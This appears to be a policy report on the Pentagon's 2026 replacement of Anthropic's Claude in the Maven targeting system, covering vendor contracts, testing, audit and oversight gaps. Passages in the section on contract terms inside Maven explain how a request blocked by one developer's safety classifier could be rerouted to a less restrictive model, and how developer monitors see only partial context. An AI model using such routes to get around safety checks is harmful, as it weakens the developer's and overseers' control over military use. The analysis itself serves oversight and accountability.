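On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that the move off Anthropic was about 90 percent complete. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had changed over "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In the published remarks he does not say what the 90 percent measured. If one of ten systems handled most of the questions, moving the other nine would count as 90 percent of the systems but less than half of the work. The figure may also have covered only reported uses.

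CSIS still said that Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's models in an explainer that mentions Google's late-April agreement. If Michael was right, Palantir presumably removed Claude in late spring or summer.

On October 5 the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people said Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used it as recently as the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran. That week included the September 29 deadline.

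Multiple sources also told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven, which seems to contradict Michael. But the BBC's report does not specify whether the late September use went through Maven. Both accounts could be accurate if Palantir changed the model behind Maven's main assistant while older functions or separate systems still used Claude. The sources included former officials and contractors, who may have learned of changes late.

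Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with published weights such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar has a commercial interest in this claim, since he also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's growth. In March, a Pentagon official had told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks by hand in Microsoft Excel. Losing Claude had therefore affected some work, although the official was not describing Maven in particular.

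When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he gave a narrower answer than the October statement. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said "Not for sort of war activities," and not for supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. He may have been speaking loosely in a live interview, or leaving room for exemptions or for Mythos, the newer Anthropic model that one BBC source said Pentagon employees had used throughout the dispute.

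Palantir and its cloud host could show whether and when Maven stopped using Claude without revealing any prompts. Requests to Claude went through the environment they maintained, so they could release a daily count of those requests. The count would not cover a contractor's own copy of Claude Code or a product that called Claude outside that environment. Testing Sankar's claim about operational impact would also require measurements of speed and error from before and after the change.

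### Why another model does not simply slot in

CSIS reports that Palantir calls its software "model-agnostic", meaning that it can work with models from different developers. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the long removal showed that such models "are not just plug and play". Both descriptions can be right, because the platform can send the same question to any connected model, while the prompts, tools and habits that people built around Claude may not suit the next one.

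A builder usually improves a prompt by reading the model's answers and adding an instruction for each fault. After some months the prompt may contain a dozen instructions that correct one model's habits. If Claude wrote too much, for example, the builder might have limited it to two sentences. A replacement that already writes briefly might meet that limit by leaving out caveats. Problems caused by a missing instruction are harder to notice. If Claude always mentioned when a report was old, nobody would have added an instruction to do so, and the replacement might not mention it.

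Models also differ in how they call tools. If a new model writes a search command in the wrong format, the software returns an error and an engineer can fix the format. A change in how often the model searches is harder to notice. In the invented case of the road-repair crew, a model that searched once would miss the report identifying the vehicles, while one that searched again in different words might find it. Changing the model could therefore create or remove an error without any visible change in the settings.

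Two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose Claude and its replacement each answer 95 percent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, each would get 50 wrong, but only two or three would be the same, so the replacement would miss about 47 that Claude had answered correctly. Real models probably share more mistakes than that because they learn from similar text. Still, an analyst who had learned to double-check Claude's dates might now need to double-check place names.

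The models also refuse different requests, and some vary more from one answer to the next. An IT contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. If so, a tester who asked each question only once could easily overrate or underrate Grok.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the lack of agents and email connections in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform. A better model in the same software would not have added either.

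### Tests that have to be repeated

Approval to run on a secret network mainly concerns security, such as who can reach the data. The process does little to test whether the model describes six vehicles correctly. A replacement for Claude needs security tests, and accuracy tests for each important use.

Before the ban, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* cited sources who expected the military to go three months or more without an equally powerful tool on classified networks. They said operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity attributes the longer estimate mainly to rebuilding connections and revalidating the systems that depend on Claude.

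The Pentagon declared the whole removal finished in just over seven months. The estimates may have been too high, particularly if some of the new models were already going through approval when Saunders spoke, or the military may have done less testing than he expected. The published information does not show which explanation is right.

Many small tools may have had no test to repeat when the model changed. A useful test needs saved questions with known answers, and US Transportation Command's staff, who aimed to build each wartime tool within a day, probably saved few. Someone could read several of the new model's answers and judge whether they looked sensible. That would catch a garbled answer but rarely one that left out a report.

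There is little public evidence of retesting. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, but it gave no results. In September Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. Users' preferences matter because people avoid tools they dislike, but a user can prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Grok's speed also doesn't address the complaint that it is inconsistent.

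In her July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what tests the department uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a particular task, and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. She noted that in its latest announcement the department had measured success only by how much its employees used AI.

Kahn told DefenseScoop that one advantage of having several models is that users can compare answers directly and learn that the systems do not all work alike (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). An analyst who saw two models disagree would have reason to look again, though agreement would be weaker evidence if both had received the same incomplete search results. According to Sankar, the people who build applications choose the model, so an investigator now also has to find out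 which one produced a given answer.

### The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes Grok. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had full authorisation to operate on those networks. In July Warren wrote that the department still had not given Congress any details of the contracts, despite earlier requests.

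OpenAI has published the most about its terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes contract language that allows the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software and other measures it puts around a model to prevent misuse. The stack includes classifiers, which sort requests or answers by type so that they can be blocked or examined, and OpenAI says it runs and updates these itself. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and the company says cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

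OpenAI claims that this gives the agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible for technical safeguards, because Anthropic could not read the scores of the one monitor that remained on Claude Gov. It is less convincing for contract wording, because Anthropic's policy banned lethal autonomous warfare outright. OpenAI's contract says the military will not use its system to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the restriction does not apply. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not weaken it. The published excerpt gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but does not explicitly exclude later versions.

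OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only arrangement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model on the weapon itself. That is a good argument about a drone that has lost its connection, but a model on a distant server could also choose a target and send the order over a network. The restriction makes little difference for Maven, because MSS is already software that staff use over a network.

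On March 2 OpenAI announced additional language that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Warren later asked whether the contract's wording on May 1 was the same as in February, so the published terms may be out of date.

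Much less is known about Google's contract. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google has confirmed the contract exists but has not commented on its details. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the full details are classified. Most of what is public comes from The Information, a technology news site. It reported that Google's models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*. Under the contract, Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

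Google's clause lists target selection among the uses that need "appropriate" human oversight. Maven would probably meet that condition, because a person approves each target and the reported wording does not define "appropriate". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). More than 600 Google employees had urged the company not to sign, but it went ahead. A larger protest in 2018 had led Google to give up its Maven contract.

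The public information about xAI's deal comes from a defence official, who confirmed to Axios in February that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reports that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Company statement with contract excerpts | Press reports of a classified contract | A defence official |
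| Where the model runs | Cloud only, on classified networks | Classified networks; details not public | Classified systems; details not public |
| Developer's own safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Developer's cleared staff | Engineers and safety researchers | Not public | Not public |
| What the developer can log | Not stated | Not public | Not public |
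| Limits on use | Lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Lawful purposes, with a statement about oversight of surveillance and autonomous weapons | Lawful purposes; any further limits not public |

### What happens to these terms inside Maven

Palantir offers language models in its platform through its own partnerships with AI companies. The companies that supplied Claude to the military had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The contract excerpt OpenAI published sets out what the Department of War may do and does not mention integrators. Palantir may have accepted the same terms in a separate contract, but no such contract is public. The Pentagon also planned a working group on AI with developers, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. OpenAI's description of the group does not mention integrators either.

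The cloud-only term can still be met fairly easily when an integrator is involved, because Palantir's platform would send each request to a model on a server and receive the answer. OpenAI's safeguards could run on that server too. OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" that the military respects its limits is harder to accept, because a classifier can examine only the text that passes through it.

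Suppose an analyst in Maven asks for the coordinates of a missile launcher. OpenAI's classifier could see the question, the assistant's standing instructions and the search results, which is more than the analyst may see. But human approval comes later, on another screen in Maven. The request would look the same whether an officer then spent an hour reviewing the target or software sent the coordinates straight to a weapon. To tell the difference, OpenAI would need records from Palantir or the military.

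Cleared staff could fill part of this gap, depending on where they work. An OpenAI engineer working beside Palantir's engineers might see an assistant's settings and notice that a search limit was hiding reports, but one in a Pentagon office would see only what people chose to show them. OpenAI does not say where its staff work or what being "in the loop" allows them to read.

The condition about intelligence agencies is the hardest to keep in a shared system. CSIS reports that parts of the US intelligence community use MSS. If an analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, opened an assistant that ran on an OpenAI model, the agency would be using OpenAI's service. Palantir could hide the model from such users, since MSS already changes its interface to suit each user's role. Stopping them from reading a summary that a Centcom analyst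 had made with the same model would be much harder. The Pentagon may have signed a further agreement since March that permits both.

Google's duty to adjust its filters could still apply through an integrator. If the government asked Google to stop blocking questions about a type of explosive, Google might learn that military users had been asking them, but it would not learn why or what they did with the answers.

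A choice of models also weakens each developer's limits, because the least restrictive model would in practice set the limit for anyone able to choose it. If OpenAI's classifier blocked a request, a user or builder might be able to send it to xAI's Grok. OpenAI would have a record of the blocked request but not of Grok's answer. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but Palantir could then offer users the remaining models.

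### What a supplier gains from seeing more

A developer that sees answers from many users can find some faults sooner. Suppose a fault makes one answer in 2,000 wrong. A command that asks 200 questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every ten days, and an analyst who noticed would probably dismiss it as an odd mistake. A developer that could examine 10,000 answers a day from all the commands would have about five wrong answers to compare each day, though someone would still have to recognise that they were wrong. Anthropic needed weeks to trace faults in its commercial products, even with far better access than it had on military networks.

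The same access would let the developer learn about operations. The number of questions about a country might rise before an attack, and the questions themselves could include the names of targets. Cleared employees have a legal duty to keep such information secret. This protects the operation but limits what they can tell uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to repair the model.

OpenAI also appears to have the kind of power over a running system that the Pentagon wrongly attributed to Anthropic. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers around its model. An update could make them block requests they had allowed the day before, by design or by mistake.

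In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's concern that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That concern applies at least as strongly to a safeguard that a supplier can update while the military is using the model. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more because the company accepted use for all lawful purposes, or the contract may require approval before an update, though the published excerpt does not mention this.

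Google's reported terms reduce this risk for the military, because the government can ask for changes to the filters and Google has no veto. They also make Google less likely to notice misuse or a fault unless the government reports it.

A supplier that cannot see what its model is doing can still have leverage if the customer has no good alternative. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that a senior official admitted in February that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult, because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic. Michael has since called reliance on a single model a mistake.

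Using several suppliers reduces that dependence, but it also gives each developer less evidence of a fault. If four developers each saw a quarter of the 10,000 daily answers, and the fault was in one company's model, that company would have little more than one spoiled answer a day to study. It would need longer to find a pattern, and its competitors' records would not help.

The military can run its own copy of a model with published weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, test it for as long as it likes and keep the same version for years. Nvidia cannot switch that copy off or use it to learn what the military is doing. Nvidia also cannot notice when the model starts giving bad answers, so the military and its integrators have to find the faults themselves.

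## Testing, record-keeping and audit of a system with many suppliers

A single answer in the Maven Smart System can now depend on Palantir's platform, a model from one of several developers, a cloud provider's computers and a tool that a military unit built for itself. US rules make the programme office, the military team that buys a system, responsible for testing the parts together. The office can find plenty of guidance on testing, but less on which records to demand from suppliers or how to show that the person who approves targets can really refuse one.

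### How the Pentagon buys software

Much of the US military's custom software goes through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020. During planning, the programme office writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, and a more senior official decides whether the work may proceed. Developers then build and release the software in short cycles, and users try each version.

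*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) lists 20 documents that staff may need during an acquisition. Only five deal specifically with AI, and all five are supplements to the main rules. A manager who doesn't know about them could follow the main rules and never learn that an AI model needs different tests from other software.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already raised this problem in 2023, when it recommended that the Pentagon and the three military departments write guidance on acquiring AI. The Pentagon agreed, but in November 2025, when Lugo and Davis compiled their list, a programme office still had to assemble that guidance from several places.

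### An imagined targeting programme

Outsiders can rarely read a real programme's plans, so Lugo and Davis invented a programme called "Targeting AI". Its software combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a person who makes the final decision. It runs on computers near the fighting, where the connection to headquarters may fail. They modelled its main function on Project Maven.

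They also invented an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights, and took it and Targeting AI through the same planning paperwork. If the rules were too vague for both programs, the problem would be the pathway in general, but if they worked for the flight planner and not for Targeting AI, the problem would have something to do with AI.

For each of five concerns, they looked for what the rules would make a team write down or decide. "Explicit" meant a direct requirement, a named role or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant guidance that was relevant but too vague for different teams to apply in the same way, and "absent" meant no meaningful guidance. Targeting AI received these scores:

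| Concern | Score | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and the rights to it | Partial | Where training data came from, how well people labelled it and which version the team used |
| Testing | Explicit | Methods specific to AI are in separate guidance that a team might overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model weights, outside components and settings |
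| Upkeep after release | Partial | How far performance may fall before someone has to retrain or re-approve the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | A required document or review showing that people can supervise and override the system |

The Pentagon's published strategy for responsible AI calls for accountable people, limits on use and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the pathway requires no oversight plan, and a team doesn't have to pass a fixed check before development begins to prove that an operator can override the software. A team could probably get through planning with a general promise that a person will review every recommendation.

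The flight planner needs less oversight than Targeting AI because a user can check a route against fuel, weight and weather, and the same inputs always give the same route. The operator of Targeting AI has to notice, often under time pressure, when the system is working outside the conditions it was built for. A useful oversight plan would state what the approving officer sees, how long the officer has, and whether the officer can open the original image with one click or has to find it on another network. These details mattered during the Iran campaign, and they are easier to settle in writing before staff have learned to use the screens.

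The score for traceability matters most for a system with many suppliers. The rules require a team to assess supply-chain risks and test security continuously, but they do not clearly require it to vet another company's general-purpose model or to record exactly which data, weights, components and settings made up each release. After a bad recommendation, the team might be unable to tell whether someone had attacked the code, corrupted the training data or tampered with an outside component. Anyone reconstructing what Maven did with the Minab school would need a record of this kind, and for a model such as Claude, the developer would have to supply part of it.

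A White House memorandum on buying AI supports contract terms for continued testing, test data that the government controls, and standards that each new version must meet. Neither the memorandum nor the Pentagon's own rules specify how large a drop in performance should force a review. Lugo and Davis fear that teams will treat a changed model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs.

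Even the "explicit" score for testing has a limited meaning. It shows that good instructions exist, not that anyone has followed them.

The study has other limits. The author with experience in defence acquisition did all the scoring, and another expert might draw the line between "explicit" and "partial" elsewhere. The scores cover only planning on paper, and in practice an office may do far more than the rules demand if it is capable, or less if it is hurried. Lugo and Davis also distinguish their imagined programme from AI that the military buys as part of a commercial platform, citing Palantir's large awards as an example, so their findings apply to Maven only indirectly. If anything, a buyer who licenses a finished platform probably has less say over its internal records than one who commissions the software.

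One proposal would add a branch for AI to the pathway. Teams would have to document their training and test data, set in advance the results that would trigger retraining or a return to an older version, and keep an unbroken record from data to released model. Human oversight would become a mandatory part of the plan. The programme office would see more of both the model and the system, but teams would have more paperwork to do before work starts, at a time when the Pentagon's leaders want less of it.

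### Faster adoption and fewer testers

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued three memos to speed up military technology, including one on AI strategy. According to *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, the strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", gives them wider access to data and removes "bureaucratic barriers". The firm expects the strategy to change how contractors write terms on intellectual property and data sharing.

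The strategy's best-known effect on contracts is the clause allowing any lawful use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026) explains that the strategy also changed the department's meaning of responsible AI, which now includes using models without a supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. Buyers are to treat a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that in October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders guidance supporting President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

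These terms cover a developer's restrictions and a model's political slant. A model could satisfy them and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The right to use a model for every lawful purpose also doesn't give the buyer test results or a description of the model's weaknesses.

A presidential directive in June requires "assurance", meaning that national security AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). But the Pentagon has cut the staff who might check whether a particular system meets that requirement. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of major systems under realistic conditions and is independent of the programmes it examines. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous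 size. Across the whole department, about 10 percent of civilian staff left in 2025, and managers did not consistently analyse how this affected readiness, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026).

Hegseth defended moving quickly in a January speech, saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The speech is quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story. Delay does leave soldiers using worse tools for longer. But some tests take minutes, and skipping those saves almost no time.

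### The office that oversees responsible AI

GAO's report came out on October 14, 2026. By February the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI. Its Chief Digital and AI Office issues guidance on using them responsibly, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out with their own staff. The office's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), which works out to one person for every 126 uses.

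In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks to put its principles into practice, and as of April 2026 it had not completed 29 of them. A council where parts of the department could discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four organisations told GAO that more collaboration would have eased difficulties they had in those months. The council still had no charter setting out roles or how often it meets. The office said it was unlikely to fill the empty posts while reorganising. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on the charter and the staffing, but had carried out neither by October 22, according to KJZZ.

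GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably have no monitoring plan, but the answers fit what Lugo and Davis found by reading the rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said the principles come from "a memo" rather than a formal instruction. Programme offices seem to treat them as less binding than an instruction.

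The oversight office also has two jobs that can conflict. Since spring 2026 it has run Maven, so it promotes the system and pays attention to its deadlines, while it is also supposed to make sure that the military uses the system responsibly. In August 2025 the Pentagon had made the office report to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who later negotiated with Anthropic. An office that runs a programme knows it better than an outsider would, but also has more reason to hope that a test turns out well.

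An earlier GAO report found that the Pentagon was still writing guidance to define the roles of the organisations involved in AI. Recommendations on identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce were still open in September 2025, and GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on them. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that defence and intelligence agencies were putting quick adoption ahead of governance.

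By November the Chief Digital and AI Office had become the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The new name changes no existing regulation. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, but an anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer does.

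Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail". People inside the department can presumably still find out, but a supplier with a safety concern, or a congressional aide with a question about Minab, may not know whom to call.

### A fault that passes three tests

Even with a well-staffed office, the developer, the integrator and the military unit may each test their part properly and still miss a fault in how the parts work together.

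The developer tests the model without the military's data. Harper reports that James Mazol, the senior Pentagon research official, has said the department cannot train a model on secret data in commercial data centres. The same presumably applies to testing. The integrator can test its functions inside the secure network, but it has to choose the cases, and it usually tests the product as delivered, before the unit changes the prompts. Stanley meant it as a compliment that operational staff "reconstruct" the process they receive, but this also means they may be using something nobody tested.

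Suppose a developer tests thousands of times whether its model obeys simple instructions, including an instruction to round numbers, and the model passes. An integrator uses the model to build an assistant that turns surveillance reports into short notes. The assistant passes a test on 200 reports because every note repeats the location exactly. Months later a unit finds the notes cluttered with figures such as "2,340 litres" and adds a line to the prompt asking for round numbers. An officer reads ten of the new notes, finds them much clearer and approves the change.

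The model now also shortens military grid references from eight digits, which mark a square 10 metres across, to six, which mark a square 100 metres across. The next person to use a note has to find a building in an area a hundred times as large, and picks the wrong one.

Nobody in this invented case was careless. The developer's test gave higher scores for the behaviour that caused the error. The integrator had tested the assistant with the old prompt. The officer was judging whether the notes were readable and had no reason to count digits.

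The first two tests could not have found this fault because it did not exist until the unit changed the prompt. If three independent tests each had a 90 percent chance of catching any given fault, only one fault in 1,000 would get past all three, but that calculation does not apply here.

Running the 200 old reports through the changed assistant would have exposed the problem in minutes, if the unit had a copy of the reports and knew that a change of wording called for a new test. Such reruns take little effort, but they catch only problems that the saved cases cover, as Anthropic found with its 25-word limit in Claude Code.

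The number of tool and model combinations to test grows quickly. If each of the 33 tools that Transcom built could run on four models, there would be 132 pairs to test, and a new version of one model would require retesting 33 of them. A military command could automate most of that work, but someone would still have to write down the right answers first.

### Replaceable models and rules that the state owns

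The most ambitious remedy would restructure the system so that the state controls which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles a task, when a version changes, what the system refuses, what it records, and who gives final approval. Wei and Shu call this control "decision sovereignty" and think a military can keep all of it while buying its models from companies.

In one proposed design, a commercial model produces only analysis, in a format common to every supplier. State-owned software chooses the model for each request, checks the answer against the military's own rules, and passes unclear or serious cases to a more senior reviewer. No output can set off an attack by itself, and staff can see which model, version, data and rules shaped each output. If a supplier withdraws, the system switches to another model or to a simpler mode.

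The military would gain a much better view of the system and its use, but it would learn nothing new about what happens inside a model. The design also would not correct bad data. The Minab database entry would have passed state-owned rules if those rules relied on the same database.

The common format can discard useful information. One model might give a two-sentence explanation of why an identification may be wrong, while another gives only a score. If the format has room only for a score, the explanation is lost. Each spare model also needs testing and secure computers to run on. Mazol called computing one of the department's biggest challenges and is asking Congress to pay for government-owned data centres.

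The state would also need engineers to build and maintain the controlling software. If it hired a contractor, it might come to depend on an integrator instead of a developer. Palantir's platform already does much of this work in Maven. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The removal of Claude provided a partial answer for a model. The Pentagon has not published an answer for Palantir, which would be far harder to replace.

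Wei and Shu have not tested the design. It is a public version of a method whose details they keep as a trade secret, so readers can judge the principles but not the product. Some of the principles, such as keeping control of when a version changes, are sensible even if the product does not work.

### Logs that investigators can join together

In the grid-reference example, an investigator would want the original report, the prompt, the model's answer and the final target file. Several organisations may hold those records, each with its own clock and numbering. The simplest improvement would be to give each request a number that stays with it at every step. An investigator could then ask each organisation for its record of that request instead of matching times by hand.

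Investigators also need to know that nobody altered a record after something went wrong. A tamper-evident log uses hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing a single letter produces a different hash. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone rewrites an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If each party regularly sent its latest hash to an outside body, such as the Pentagon's inspector general, that body could detect if a party replaced its whole log, without holding any secret text.

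A hash cannot show that a record was true or complete when someone made it. If an assistant never saved its search results, the log would lack them and still pass the hash check. The military would have to decide in advance what every tool must record, including the tools that units build themselves.

Limited storage space is a weak reason for not keeping the text. If 100,000 people each sent 20 requests a day, and each request with its answer took up 10 kilobytes, the text would total about 7 terabytes a year. Saving the search results too might raise that to about 70 terabytes, still far less than the 11,500 terabytes that Microsoft reportedly stored for the Israeli military.

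Security is a better objection, because an enemy who obtained a complete log would learn what US intelligence knew, what it was looking for and how its analysts think. The risk would be lower if each part of the log stayed with its present owner and the parts were joined only for an investigation. The military and its investigators would then see the system and its use much more clearly than they do now. Developers would see no more than they do now, unless someone showed them an entry. The technique is well established, since website certificates already depend on public logs of this type, but nobody has publicly reported using it to connect several AI suppliers in a targeting system.

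### Incident reports that developers can read

Developers could learn a good deal from fault reports with the secrets removed. For the invented assistant, one sentence would be enough to report that the model also shortens map references when told to round figures. That sentence would mention no place, unit or operation, but the developer could use it to reproduce the fault with made-up reports, correct it in the next version and warn other customers.

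Someone with a clearance would have to write each fault report for the developer, and another person would have to approve its release. This might take an hour for a simple fault, but other faults are hard to describe without revealing classified information. If a model failed only on data from one type of sensor, even naming the task could reveal that the sensor exists. Reports that are harmless individually might together show which regions or weapons the military was working on, and an enemy who obtained them would learn how to confuse the model. An officer could delay some reports or release them only to cleared staff at the developer.

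The closest thing to a trial is the fix for Claude's refusals at the CDC, which involved a commercial model and ordinary office channels. After the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, a report giving only the model's name and the type of mistake would have been enough for that model's developer to know it had something to investigate, and for the other developers to know they did not.

### Independent auditors with clearances

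An auditor with the right clearance could follow one target from the first report to the approval and question each party involved. Of the remedies, only such an audit would let a single outsider see the model's tests, the system and its use together. The public would see only the findings the government agreed to release.

The United States already has auditors who could do some of this work. GAO has a framework for auditing AI that covers design, development, deployment and monitoring. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* examined how that office governs and buys its systems. Their AI audits have dealt mostly with plans, staff positions and procedures. Nobody has published an audit that compares a sample of Maven's recommendations with the evidence behind them.

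Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, according to Harper. Suppose auditors checked the files on 300 of those targets, chosen at random. If 2 percent of all the files contained a serious error, the sample would almost certainly include at least one such file. If only one file in 1,000 did, which would still mean 13 targets, the auditors would have about a one-in-four chance of finding any. A random audit can therefore show whether errors are common but will often miss rare ones. To find those, auditors would need to look at complaints, dismissed warnings and strikes that hit something unexpected.

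At four hours a file, five auditors working full time would finish the sample in six weeks. Getting them in place would take longer. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. A Senate committee requested GAO's latest review in 2024, and the report came out in October 2026, after the department had replaced the model that Maven used during the war. An audit that slow comes too late to protect anyone from the system it examines, though it can improve the next one. Auditors who worked alongside the programme all year would be quicker, but they would need protection from its managers, who might not want to hear about problems.

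### Duties that pass down the contracts

The programme office can set requirements in its contract with the integrator and oblige the integrator to pass them on to its own suppliers. A developer might have to disclose its test results and the model's known weaknesses, and give notice before releasing a new version. A cloud provider might have to keep its records for a fixed period. The integrator might have to list every model its product calls, including those inside another company's service.

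Lugo and Davis describe an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a product's models, data sources and training settings. Developers are unlikely to fully disclose their training data, because competitors would want to see it, but an exact version number and a date would be enough for many purposes. With those details on record, the Air Force could have found most uses of Claude by searching a database instead of sending contractors a form.

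Notice of changes may be more useful than extensive documentation delivered at the start. If OpenAI's contract required it to give notice of the date and purpose of every update to its safeguards, a Maven user who suddenly got refusals could find out whether the safeguards had changed that day. Requiring the military to approve each update first would be safer for operations under way but would delay urgent corrections.

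The military has passed duties down a supply chain before. Companies that supplied Claude had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, and contractors had to certify that they had removed Anthropic's products. As both examples show, a signature proves only that a company accepted a duty, and someone still has to check whether it did the work. Small suppliers may also find the paperwork too expensive and stop bidding, which would leave the military with fewer models to choose from.

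Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg has ordered officials to remove accounting, audit and compliance barriers that keep ordinary companies out of defence work, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*. The order concerns business rules, not tests of AI, but requiring a new list of documents from every supplier would conflict with its aim. A short clause on versions, changes and records would be easier to defend than a general demand for transparency.

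Contract officers could at least copy what has worked elsewhere. But in a GAO review of how agencies buy AI, officials at the Pentagon and three other agencies said they were not prepared to collect lessons from their purchases because no policy required it. One office may therefore have negotiated a good clause on testing or data rights without other offices hearing about it. The Army could cover the whole Maven platform by including such a clause in its next contract with Palantir.

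## Who answers in law and morality when knowledge is divided

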